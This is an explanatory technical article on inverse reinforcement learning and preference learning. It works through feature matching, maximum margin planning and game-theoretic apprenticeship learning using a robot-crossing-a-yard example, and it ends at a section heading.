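# Inverse reinforcement learning from feature counts, and what learning from preferences changes

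## Rewards, feature counts and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores each situation with a number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this rule and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) notes that the name covers both the problem and the methods for solving it. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with introducing the problem in 1998. Control theorists had an older version called inverse optimal control. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) cites work on it by Rudolf Kalman from 1964.

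The practical motive for inverse reinforcement learning is that people can often do a task without being able to write down its reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, the number of lane changes, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these, and showing someone how to drive is much easier than choosing the weights. Abbeel and Ng could both drive but did not believe they could specify the weights with any confidence, and they report that in practice engineers adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

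Learning a reward is more useful than copying the expert's actions when conditions change. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. Traffic differs on every trip, and copying the expert's turns doesn't help at an intersection the expert never reached. A reward that favors fast roads with few stop signs still applies on streets that appear in no demonstration. This reasoning rests on the belief that the reward is the most compact and transferable description of a task, which Abbeel and Ng rightly call a presupposition of the whole field.

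### The forward problem, and a yard to cross

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions.

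The return of a trajectory is its total reward. Many methods discount the return by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and with γ = 1, all rewards count equally. A γ below 1 also keeps the return of an infinitely long trajectory finite, as long as the rewards are bounded. The value of a policy is its expected return, which is the average over the trajectories it might produce.

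The running example is a delivery robot that must cross a partly grassy yard by one of three routes. Each step gives a reward of −p, and each grass cell adds a further −q. The robot always moves as intended, and a run ends when it arrives. There is no discounting, so the return of a route is the sum of its rewards.

| Route | Steps | Grass cells | Cost | Cost when p = q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
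| A | 8 | 0 | 8p | 8 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 5p + 2q | 7 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4p + 4q | 8 |

At p = q = 1 the best route is B, which cuts one corner of the lawn. The routes all the way round and straight across tie at 8. Finding the best route when p and q are known is the forward problem, which is trivial with three routes. In the inverse problem, we see the robot take route B and have to infer p and q.

### Ng and Russell's problem, and its many answers

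Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assume that an agent behaves optimally in a Markov decision process with an unknown reward, and they try to recover that reward. They treat three cases. In the first two, the observer knows the whole policy, and the reward is either a table with one entry per state or, for very large state spaces, a linear function. In the third, more realistic case, the observer has only a finite set of trajectories.

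Their main result describes every reward under which a given policy is optimal, and the argument is short. Write a₁ for the action that the policy takes in each state, P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under that action, and Pₐ for the table under some other action a. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state. The value of each state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next, so V = R + γP₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, with I the identity matrix. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, lays out, the reward of the current state is the same whatever the agent does there. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when a₁ leads to next states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action does: P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. Substituting for V gives

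(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Any R that satisfies these inequalities explains the behaviour. R = 0 always satisfies them, as does any reward that is the same in every state, because every policy is then optimal, including the expert's. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. Useful rewards are not unique either, because multiplying R by any positive number preserves the inequalities.

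The yard shows how much is left open even after one throws out the silly answers. Route B is at least as cheap as A when 5p + 2q ≤ 8p, that is, when q is at most 1.5p. It is at least as cheap as C when q is at least 0.5p. So a robot that takes B tells an observer that a grass cell costs somewhere between half a step and one and a half steps, and tells the observer nothing about the absolute size of either cost. Costs of 1 and 1 fit, and so do 10 and 10, or 10 and 14, or 0 and 0. (A constant charge per step is not harmless here as it is in an endless run. Runs stop on arrival, so the charge favours short routes.)

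Ng and Russell added tie-breaking rules to choose among the rewards that make the expert optimal, as Jordan Alexander describes in *Learning from humans*, a 2018 article in The Gradient. Their method limits the size of the rewards and looks for one with a large gap between the best action and the second best, while a penalty pushes most states' rewards to zero. Linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation technique, can find this reward. The rules are sensible, but they reflect the designer's preferences, and nothing in the expert's behaviour shows that the expert's own reward is zero in most states. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) concludes more cautiously that a method should return the set of rewards that fit, and formal work since 2020 has tried to determine how large that set is.

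Mario Martin, in lecture slides for the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, lists two further difficulties. The method assumes the expert is optimal, and its basic version needs the expert's complete policy, but observers usually see only a few traces of behaviour.

### Linear rewards and what they buy

Driving has too many states to list a reward for each one, so the usual approach is to describe each state by a few features. A feature is a number computed from the state, which can indicate, for example, whether the car has just hit another car or is in the middle lane. If φ(s) is the list of k features of state s, a linear reward is the weighted sum R(s) = w · φ(s), where w is a list of k weights. Abbeel and Ng scale the features to lie between 0 and 1 and require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1.

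From linearity follows the identity on which most of the subject rests. Start with the value of a policy π:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π ]

Here E means the average over the trajectories that π produces, and sₜ is the state at time t. Replace the reward by its weighted sum:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) | π ]

The weights are the same at every time step and in every trajectory, so they come out of both the sum and the average:

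V(π) = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π ] = w · μ(π)

The list μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, one number for each of the k features. The policy's value depends only on these numbers and the weights w, however complicated the policy is. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal value under every w, even if they act differently from moment to moment. The first generation of algorithms used this fact to do as well as an expert without finding the expert's weights.

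The identity is exact for any policy, good or bad, but it depends on the list of features. If the owner of the yard also minds noise under the bedroom window, and no feature measures noise, two policies can have the same μ even though one makes more noise there.

The feature count of a trajectory τ, which Gammelli and colleagues write f(τ), is the sum of each feature along that trajectory, discounted if the method uses discounting. The feature expectation of a policy, μ(π), is the average of f(τ) over all the trajectories the policy might produce. In the yard, one feature equals 1 for every cell the robot enters and the other equals 1 if that cell is grass, so the counts are (8, 0) for route A, (5, 2) for B and (4, 4) for C, and the weights are (−p, −q). If a policy tosses a fair coin at the gate to choose between A and C, its feature expectations are (6, 2), even though each run takes either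 eight steps or four.

An observer who does not know the policy has to estimate μ(π) by averaging the feature counts of recorded trajectories, as Abbeel and Ng do. For the coin-tossing robot, the estimate settles near (6, 2) with many recordings, but with only one it is either (8, 0) or (4, 4), both far from the true value.

### Judging instead of demonstrating

The methods described so far learn from demonstrations, which are trajectories that an expert produced to show the task. For some tasks, nobody can produce them. The Gradient mentions running in a physics simulator, where anyone can see whether the simulated body runs properly, but almost no one could specify the controls that make it do so. Someone who can't demonstrate a task can still offer a comparison, which is a judgement that one trajectory is better than another.

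To get from comparisons to a reward one needs an assumption about how judges choose. The most common is the Bradley-Terry model, which carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, the statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each option a score and makes the chance of choosing an option a logistic function of the difference in scores. With the return G of a trajectory as its score, the chance that a judge prefers B to A is

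P(B over A) = exp(G_B) / (exp(G_A) + exp(G_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G_B − G_A))).

When p = q = 1, the returns of A and B are −8 and −7. The difference is 1, so the chance of preferring B to A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A and C tie, so the chance of preferring either one is one half. Doubling p and q leaves the order of the routes unchanged but widens the gap between A and B to 2, which raises the chance of preferring B to about 0.88. So in this model the overall size of the reward also reflects how consistent the judge is.

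Comparisons can rule out some rewards that demonstrations can't. The all-zero reward fits any demonstration, but under the Bradley-Terry model it predicts that a judge will choose each option in a pair half the time, and a judge who picks B over A 73 times in 100 contradicts it. Different rewards can still fit the same comparison equally well. For a linear reward, the gap in returns is w · (f(B) − f(A)), which here is 3p − 2q, so penalties of 3 per step and 4 per grass cell give the same gap of 1 as penalties of 1 and 1. The Bradley-Terry model also treats a judge's mistakes as random, but a judge who can't see the lawn from where they watch will make the same mistake every time.

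The word "preference" has two meanings in this literature, and papers switch between them. When Abbeel and Ng write of a driver's preference for the middle lane, they mean something the driver values, which is a component of w. In "preference-based learning", a preference is a judgement between two options, which is evidence about w and may be wrong. This report always calls the judgement a "comparison". The best-known use of comparisons today is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward to people's judgements of a language model's answers and then train the model with that reward. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* describes it, like inverse reinforcement learning, as a case of learning rewards from data.

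### What to ask of each method

Three practical questions distinguish the methods more usefully than where they get their evidence or how they resolve the ambiguity. One is who supplies the features. Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that several early methods used weighted sums of hand-picked features. In the yard, somebody decided in advance that grass matters and puddles do not, and more data about routes cannot correct that choice.

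The methods also differ in what the human must be able to do. Ng and Russell assume an expert who acts optimally. Abbeel and Ng assume one who is trying to maximise the reward, whether or not they succeed. In preference learning, the human need only recognise the better of two attempts, though somebody or something must produce attempts worth judging.

The last question is whether the method needs a model of the environment, meaning the transition probabilities or a simulator that stands in for them. Osa and colleagues use this question to divide the field into model-based and model-free methods. Ng and Russell's inequality contains the tables P₁ and Pₐ, so writing it down requires knowing how the world responds to each action. A map is enough for the yard, but the requirement is much harder to meet for a robot that handles objects because friction and contact are difficult to model accurately,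 as Gammelli and colleagues point out.

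## 2000 to 2007, matching the expert's feature counts

Many rewards satisfy the inequalities in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, so the designer needs a rule for choosing one. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng found a way to use demonstrations without having to identify the correct reward. They wanted a policy that does as well as the expert under the expert's own reward. If that reward is linear in the features, it is enough to match the expert's feature expectations, which an observer can estimate by counting features in recorded demonstrations, without knowing the reward's weights.

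The method needs a list of features, recordings of the expert, a model or simulator of the environment, and a reinforcement learning routine that finds the best policy for any given reward.

### The algorithm

1. Average the discounted feature counts of the recorded trajectories. This gives an estimate of the expert's feature expectations, μ_E.
2. Pick any policy to start with and compute its feature expectations, μ₀.
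3. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin: t = max over w of the smallest w · (μ_E − μⱼ), where j runs over those policies.
4. If the margin t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
5. Otherwise find the best policy for the reward w · φ(s), compute its feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 3.

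Each policy, including the expert's, is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Step 3 finds the direction that separates the expert from all the apprentice's attempts by the widest margin. Abbeel and Ng point out that a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points by the widest possible margin, solves the same problem. The length of w must be limited because otherwise doubling w would double the margin.

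Abbeel and Ng call step 3 a guess at the expert's reward. Paul Christiano, in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, prefers to call the weights w a classifier, a test that separates the expert from every attempt so far. Step 5 then searches for behaviour that passes the test. Christiano's description better fits what the weights do, as a small example will show.

When the algorithm stops, it has produced a collection of policies. For any weights of length at most 1, at least one policy does as well as the expert to within ε, but which one depends on the weights, which remain unknown. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to finish. A designer can examine the policies and pick an acceptable one; with k features, some subset of at most k + 1 policies always suffices. Alternatively, a quadratic program can find the mixture of policies whose average feature counts are closest to μ_E. The apprentice then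 draws one policy at random from the mixture at the start of each run and follows it to the end.

### Why matching is enough

Suppose the finished policy π has feature expectations within distance ε of the expert's. Under the true weights w*, the difference in value is

|V(π) − V(expert)| = |w* · μ(π) − w* · μ_E| = |w* · (μ(π) − μ_E)|.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits a product of two lists of numbers to the product of their lengths, so

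|w* · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε.

Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1. A vector's Euclidean length never exceeds that sum, so the length of w* is also at most 1. The bound on the performance gap holds for every weight vector that meets this requirement, including the expert's, so the apprentice can perform nearly as well as the expert without learning the expert's weights.

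That is a strong result, but good performance is not evidence that the weights from step 3 are right. The guarantee no longer applies if someone uses those weights in a new environment.

### The yard, by projection

Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, which needs no quadratic program during the search. It keeps a single point, the feature counts of the best mixture of policies so far, and uses the vector from that point to the expert's feature counts as the next reward weights. After finding each new policy, it draws a line from the current point to the new policy's feature counts and moves to the point on that line closest to the expert's.

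Suppose an observer records ten crossings of the yard. The robot takes route B eight times and routes A and C once each. The crossings average 5.2 steps and 2.0 grass cells, so μ_E = (5.2, 2.0). Let the first policy be route A, with counts (8, 0).

The first weights are (5.2, 2.0) − (8, 0) = (−2.8, 2.0). They penalise steps and reward grass because the expert takes fewer steps and walks on more grass than route A. Rewarding grass is wrong if grass is a nuisance. Under these weights A scores −22.4, B scores −10 and C scores −3.2, so the best policy is C, straight across the lawn. Projecting the expert's point onto the line from A to C gives a point 0.6 of the way along, which is the mixture (5.6, 2.4).

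The next weights are (5.2, 2.0) − (5.6, 2.4) = (−0.4, −0.4). Now A and C both score −3.2 and B scores −2.8, so the algorithm finds B. Two more projections bring the mixture's feature counts close to the expert's.

| Weights on (steps, grass) | Best route | Mixture afterwards | Distance to expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | (8, 0) | 3.44 |
| (−2.8, 2.0) | C | (5.6, 2.4) | 0.57 |
| (−0.4, −0.4) | B | (5.14, 2.09) | 0.11 |
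| (0.06, −0.09) | A | (5.22, 2.03) | 0.04 |

The last row of weights rewards extra steps. An observer who took these final weights as the best estimate of the reward would wrongly conclude that taking more steps is one of the robot's goals. The weights give only the direction of the remaining error, and they do not necessarily improve from one round to the next.

The version with the quadratic program would stop once it had routes A, B and C, because a mixture of 10%, 80% and 10% reproduces (5.2, 2.0) exactly. That mixture also reproduces the expert's lapses. If each step and each grass cell adds a penalty of 1, the expert's average penalty is 7.2 and so is the apprentice's, although route B alone has a penalty of 7. Christiano notes that the framework never does better than the expert and copies every quirk that the features can measure, which is true of the mixture. A designer who inspects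 the collection and picks route B does better than the expert, but only by using their own judgement.

Christiano also describes what can happen when the apprentice can't match the expert's feature counts. In his example, a human expert playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the apprentice can't do. The algorithm may then weight the star heavily because collecting it distinguishes the human's play from the apprentice's. Trained to chase stars it can't get, the apprentice ends with few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in another way. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the apprentice can find the best policy for each reward function it is given.

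### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

With k features, the algorithm stops after at most a number of rounds of the order of

k / ((1 − γ)² ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ) ε) ).

The proof tracks the distance to the expert's feature counts. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, so its discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and the feature counts of any two policies are at most √k/(1 − γ) apart. While the distance is above ε, each round multiplies it by at most √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²). The number of rounds is therefore at most the number of times this factor must be applied to reduce √k/(1 − γ) to ε.

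The second theorem concerns the demonstrations. To be within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to record

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories. For each feature, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of m recordings lies far from the true mean. Requiring every one of the k averages to be within ε/(2√k) of its mean keeps the whole list within ε/2, and the search uses up the other half.

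Neither formula includes the number of states, because the algorithm compares lists of k numbers, not policies state by state. The complexity of the expert's policy does not matter either, a point stressed in a University of Toronto lecture. The work that grows with the number of states is in step 5, where a reinforcement learning routine must solve the whole problem once per round.

The formulas are worst-case guarantees and a poor guide to practice. For 15 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible value, and 95% confidence, the second theorem's bound is about 19,000 demonstrations, but Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, which also had 15 features, used only one demonstration. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, later proved a bound for their own algorithm that grows only with the logarithm of k, and they believe the same analysis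 applies to the projection method.

### The grid and the highway

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The agent tried to move in one of four directions, but 30% of the time the action failed and it moved at random. Abbeel and Ng divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave each region one feature, which was 1 when the agent was inside. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward, and the expert followed the optimal policy. The two versions of the algorithm converged at similar rates, with the projection version slightly faster.

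They then varied the number of recorded trajectories and compared the method with three simple ways of copying the expert. The first repeated the expert's action in any state that appeared in the recordings and acted at random elsewhere. The other two learned one rule for each region, either choosing each action as often as the expert did there or always taking the expert's most frequent one. The algorithm approached the expert's performance with far fewer trajectories than any of the three. It needed even fewer when they specified in advance which regions carried a reward.

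The comparison favours the method in some ways. The score was the value of the best policy in the collection, and someone without the true reward could not tell for certain which policy that was. The baselines were weak, since acting at random in unfamiliar states works badly on a grid this large. The features matched the reward exactly because Abbeel and Ng built the reward from them.

The second experiment had no true reward. In a highway simulator, a car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Five of the 15 features described the car's lateral position, and the other ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from careful driving to hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm ran for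 30 rounds per style, and the researchers chose a policy by inspection.

The table gives some of the results for three styles. The expert and learned rows list feature expectations, which here amount to shares of driving time.

| Style | | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Expert | 0.000 | 0.133 | 0.203 | 0.598 | 0.066 |
| | Learned | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.229 | 0.604 | 0.076 |
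| | Weight | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty | Expert | 0.117 | 0.063 | 0.467 | 0.470 | 0.000 |
| | Learned | 0.133 | 0.105 | 0.320 | 0.576 | 0.000 |
| | Weight | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Middle lane | Expert | 0.060 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Learned | 0.054 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Weight | 0.009 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

Abbeel and Ng judged by eye that the learned driving resembled the demonstration in every case. The weights mostly look sensible. The nice driver's weights penalise collisions and favour the right lane, and the nasty driver's weights reward collisions. But the weights for the middle-lane driver, who was supposed to ignore other cars, include a small reward for hitting them. Matching feature counts can't distinguish indifference to collisions from a mild preference for them when both produce the same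 driving.

The nasty driver's row also shows that a policy chosen by inspection may match the expert only loosely. The expert spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, and the chosen policy spent 32%. A person looked at the candidates and judged this one's behaviour close enough to the expert's, but the algorithm did not learn from that judgement.

### What the feature list settles in advance

All the guarantees so far assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. Suppose the yard also has a route D, which takes 5 steps and crosses 2 grass cells, like B, but also crosses a flower bed. Flower beds are not a listed feature, so B and D have the same counts, (5, 2). An apprentice that replaces every B with a D would match the expert's feature counts exactly but trample the flowers each time.

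The raw recordings contain the difference, since they show that the expert never entered the flower bed, but the averaging in step 1 discards it. Maximum entropy methods, which came soon afterwards, choose among matching policies by maximizing entropy, but they also use only the listed features.

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) measures how much value a learner can lose when its feature list is incomplete. It scales the true weight vector to length 1 and defines the teaching risk, ρ, as the length of the part that lies in directions the learner can't observe. If the learner matches the teacher exactly on the features it observes, the gap in true value between their policies is at most ρ times the distance between the policies' full feature expectations. Suppose the learner can't observe flower cells, and steps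 and grass cells each carry a penalty of 1. If the penalty for a flower cell is 10, ρ is about 0.99; if it is 0.1, ρ is about 0.07. Calculating ρ requires the true weights, so a teacher can use it to decide which feature to add, but a learner alone can't use it to discover that a feature is missing.

Their simplest example is a corridor of five cells whose rewards rise from left to right, with a learner that observes only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy goes to the right-hand end and then moves back and forth between the last two cells. The learner can't distinguish this policy from its mirror image, which goes to the left-hand end, where rewards are lowest. A teacher can limit the harm by demonstrating a worse policy, which moves between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, because the mirror image of that policy is less harmful.

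Abbeel and Ng give a bound for the case where the features don't fully capture the true reward. If the true reward is R(s) = w* · φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the part the features miss in state s, then the apprentice's maximum shortfall from the expert grows by at most an amount proportional to the largest error in any state. They call this graceful degradation. Errors accumulate over a run, however, so a small omission is harmless only if the robot doesn't encounter it constantly. An error of size e in every state can add up to e/(1 − γ) over a discounted run, and a comparison between two policies can count it twice. Syed and Schapire's version of the theorem includes a term of 2e/(1 − γ), which at γ = 0.99 is 200 times the error in a single state.

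Assuming that the reward is linear in the features looks less restrictive when there are many features. Abbeel and Ng note that a linear reward can represent any reward if each state-action pair has its own feature. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, add that features can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the state, so linearity in the features is not very restrictive by itself.

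Using one feature for each pair of state and action greatly increases the number of demonstrations required by Abbeel and Ng's theorem. The 128 by 128 grid has 65,536 such pairs. At the accuracy and confidence used above, the theorem requires about 100,000 demonstrations with 64 features and about 190 million with 65,536. Syed and Schapire's logarithmic bound barely doubles between the two, but this is partly because it requires the weights to sum to 1. A reward that penalises 4,000 cells by one unit each has weights that sum to 4,000. Dividing them all by 4,000 shrinks the differences between policies by the same factor, so the estimates must be 4,000 times more precise to detect them.

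A full table of features also can't generalize, which is the reason for using features. Each weight applies to only one cell, so it tells us nothing about places the expert never visited, while a weight on "grass" applies to all grass. Matching a full table means copying how often the expert takes each action in each state, which is close to the direct copying that inverse reinforcement learning was meant to improve on.

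Feature matching is still in use. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) adjusts the policy directly until its expected features match the expert's, without a separate step that searches for a reward. It also addresses the question of who supplies the features, which remains from the original algorithm. According to the paper, one generally cannot ensure a rich enough list of features without privileged information, so its method learns them instead.

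### Maximum margin planning

A mobile robot that crosses open country has a new map, start and goal on every trip, so matching average feature counts in one environment isn't much use to it. It needs a rule that turns terrain features into costs, so that an ordinary route planner picks the sort of path a person would pick. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) learn such a rule from example paths over several maps.

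They ask for weights under which each example path beats every other path on its map, and beats very different paths by more. A loss L(y) measures how far a path y departs from the example, for instance by the number of cells that the expert did not visit. In a simplified form, the problem is to minimise

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the slacks ζᵢ)

subject to w · f(example i) + ζᵢ ≥ w · f(y) + L(y) for every path y on map i. The slack ζᵢ lets an example break the rule at a price, and the constant C sets that price. The margin has to vary with the path. If the example had to beat every path by the same fixed amount, it would have to beat itself.

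In the yard, suppose the example is route B, and six of A's cells and three of C's lie off it. With no slack, the conditions are 3p − 2q ≥ 6 and 2q − p ≥ 3. The smallest weights that satisfy both are p = 4.5 and q = 3.75. The earlier analysis could only place the penalty for a grass cell between 0.5 and 1.5 times the penalty for a step, while this method returns 0.83. The extra precision comes from the designer's loss and the preference for small weights.

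Route D has a different effect here than under matching. It has the same feature counts as B, so no weights can make B cost less than D. But D departs from B's path, so its loss is positive, and the slack must be at least L(D). Persistent slack may therefore mean that a feature is missing, although an erratic expert also causes slack. The learned costs still can't make the planner avoid the flowers.

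The constraints cover every possible path, too many to list. Ratliff and colleagues give the planner a map with a discount on cells the expert avoided, so that wrong paths look better than they are. They compare the feature counts of the path it finds with those of the example, move the weights towards the example's counts and away from the planner's, and repeat. Each round takes one run of a fast planner such as A*, the standard shortest-path search.

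They tested it on a satellite image, with features based on five classes of colour. After training on a single example path along a road, the planner followed roads in a different part of the image. After an example that kept to the trees, it stayed in the trees. In a second experiment, with laser range data from a helicopter, the planner often matched the desired path on unseen terrain and otherwise kept to the roads. A classifier that predicted the expert's next move was right 70 to 85% of the time but produced poor paths, presumably because small mistakes accumulate along a route. Costs that a trainer assigned by hand also did worse, even though the trainer had already seen the maps that the new method had learned.

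Ratliff and colleagues make a good case that matching the expert's feature expectations is too strong a requirement. An apprentice that matches them is nearly as good as the expert under every linear reward, and guaranteeing that takes strong assumptions about the expert and the environment. Their own method is meant only to predict the expert's routes and does not assume that a true reward exists. Its drawback, which another University of Toronto lecture points out, is that it handles an inconsistent expert poorly. If ten recordings of the yard include routes A, B and C, each route has to score better than the other two. No weights can satisfy that, so the slack variables have to absorb the contradiction. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, soon extended the method to add new features as it learns.

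### Playing against the worst reward

Syed and Schapire object that Abbeel and Ng's bound also keeps the apprentice from doing much better than the expert. The apprentice's performance is within ε of the expert's, so it does badly if the expert does. To avoid this, they assume that the designer knows the sign of every weight, for example that more speed is good and more collisions are bad. If each feature is defined so that more of it is better, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

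They then set up a game. The apprentice chooses a mixture of policies, an opponent chooses the weights, and the apprentice wins the amount by which its value exceeds the expert's. The value of the game is

v* = max over mixtures ψ, min over weights w, of w · (μ(ψ) − μ_E).

The value of the game, v*, is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent has to choose the reward weights first, and the best policy for any fixed weights does at least as well as the expert. If v* is positive, the apprentice beats the expert under every admissible reward.

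In the yard, lower is better for both features, steps and grass. The expert averages (5.2, 2.0) and route B has counts of (5, 2), so B is better on steps and equal on grass. A mixture of 96% B and 4% A has counts of (5.12, 1.92), which is 0.08 better than the expert on each feature. An apprentice using this mixture beats the expert by 0.08 for any nonnegative weights that sum to 1, whereas one that matched the expert's counts would have copied the detours.

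To solve the game, Syed and Schapire keep one weight per feature, starting with equal weights. In each round they find the best policy for the current weights, then shift weight from features where that policy does well relative to the expert to features where it does worse. The final apprentice picks one of these policies uniformly at random. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for the projection method.

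They tested it in a driving simulator with three features: speed, contact with other cars, and leaving the road.

| | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method copied both experts faithfully, while the game-theoretic method improved on both because the designer had supplied the signs of the feature weights. The bad expert was trying to hit cars and leave the road, so judged by that expert's goals, the game-theoretic apprentice did terribly. The game-theoretic method assumes that the designer partly knows what counts as better, and it uses the expert to fill in the rest. Where the designer is unsure of a sign, Syed and Schapire advise including both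 the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the apprentice goes back to mimicking the expert.

Critics of worst-case methods usually complain that they are too cautious. Brown, Niekum and Petrik give the example of a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red flooring because it might be lava. They describe LPAL, a linear-programming successor to Syed and Schapire's game, as one of the methods that optimise for the worst case. Their alternative keeps a probability distribution over rewards and lets the user balance average performance against performance in the worst few per cent of cases.

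The complaint applies less directly to the original game, because the opponent there minimises the apprentice's advantage over the expert. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) illustrates the difference with a choice of routes. An apprentice that must never do worse than the expert keeps to the expert's route, even when another route would be safer in the worst case, because that other route does worse than the expert's under one possible reward. This caution about departing from the expert can leave the apprentice exposed to a danger that the expert happened to accept.

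Syed and Schapire's algorithm can also run without an expert, in which case it maximises the worst possible value. In their simulator, the resulting policy drove as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road. The result is less appealing in the yard. The penalty could be as high as 8 for route A and 5 for route B, but it is 4 for route C whatever the weights are, so the robot takes route C straight across the lawn. The worst case depends on how the designer scaled the features.

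### A dog on rough ground

All these methods require the expert to demonstrate a whole task. *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion* (Kolter, Abbeel and Ng, 2007) deals with a task that nobody could demonstrate in full. LittleDog, a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints built by Boston Dynamics, had to cross a board of steep, irregular terrain. Even an expert would struggle to choose the best position for every footstep on the way across.

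An expert can, however, sketch a sensible path for the body and see when a foot has landed in a bad place. The control system had matching levels, with one planner choosing a path for the body and another choosing footholds along it. The reward for a foothold was a weighted sum of features such as the slope and roughness of the ground at several scales and the size of the triangle formed by the three standing feet. Kolter and colleagues set the reward of a body position to the average reward of the footholds around it. The body reward is therefore a weighted sum of the averaged features with the same weights w, so advice at either level constrains w.

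A demonstrated path supplies the kind of constraint that maximum margin planning uses, namely that the path should score higher than the alternatives. A corrected footstep supplies a simpler one. If the expert marks s′ as the right place for the foot, then for every other place s″ within reach,

w · φ(s′) ≥ w · φ(s″) + 1 − ξ,

where ξ is a slack that tolerates mistakes. One optimisation then finds the weights that best satisfy both kinds of advice.

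The training data, one body path and 20 corrected footsteps on an easy board, took about ten minutes to collect. The robot then crossed that board and a much harder one it had not trained on.

| | Path and footsteps | Footsteps only | Path only | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training board (seconds) | 31.03 | 33.46 | Fell | 40.25 |
| Harder board (seconds) | 35.25 | 45.70 | Fell | Fell |

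The robot crossed the harder board by a roundabout route when given only footstep advice, and it fell on both boards when given only path advice. Kolter and colleagues had spent several weeks tuning controllers by hand, and none of those controllers did significantly better than the one learned in ten minutes. The table gives one time per condition, so the two-second difference on the training board means little, but the falls and the ten-second gap on the harder board are more convincing.

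Footstep corrections required less from the expert than any demonstration described so far. Kolter and colleagues watched the robot walk, waited for a poor step and pointed to a better one, so they were judging the robot's own behaviour. Each correction in effect compares the chosen foothold with each of the others within reach. The method assumes that the best-looking foothold has the highest immediate reward, even though a good step can matter mainly for the step it makes possible next. Kolter and colleagues had still chosen the features and the division into levels themselves, so the expert could correct only the weights.

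## From 2007, probability models of an imperfect expert

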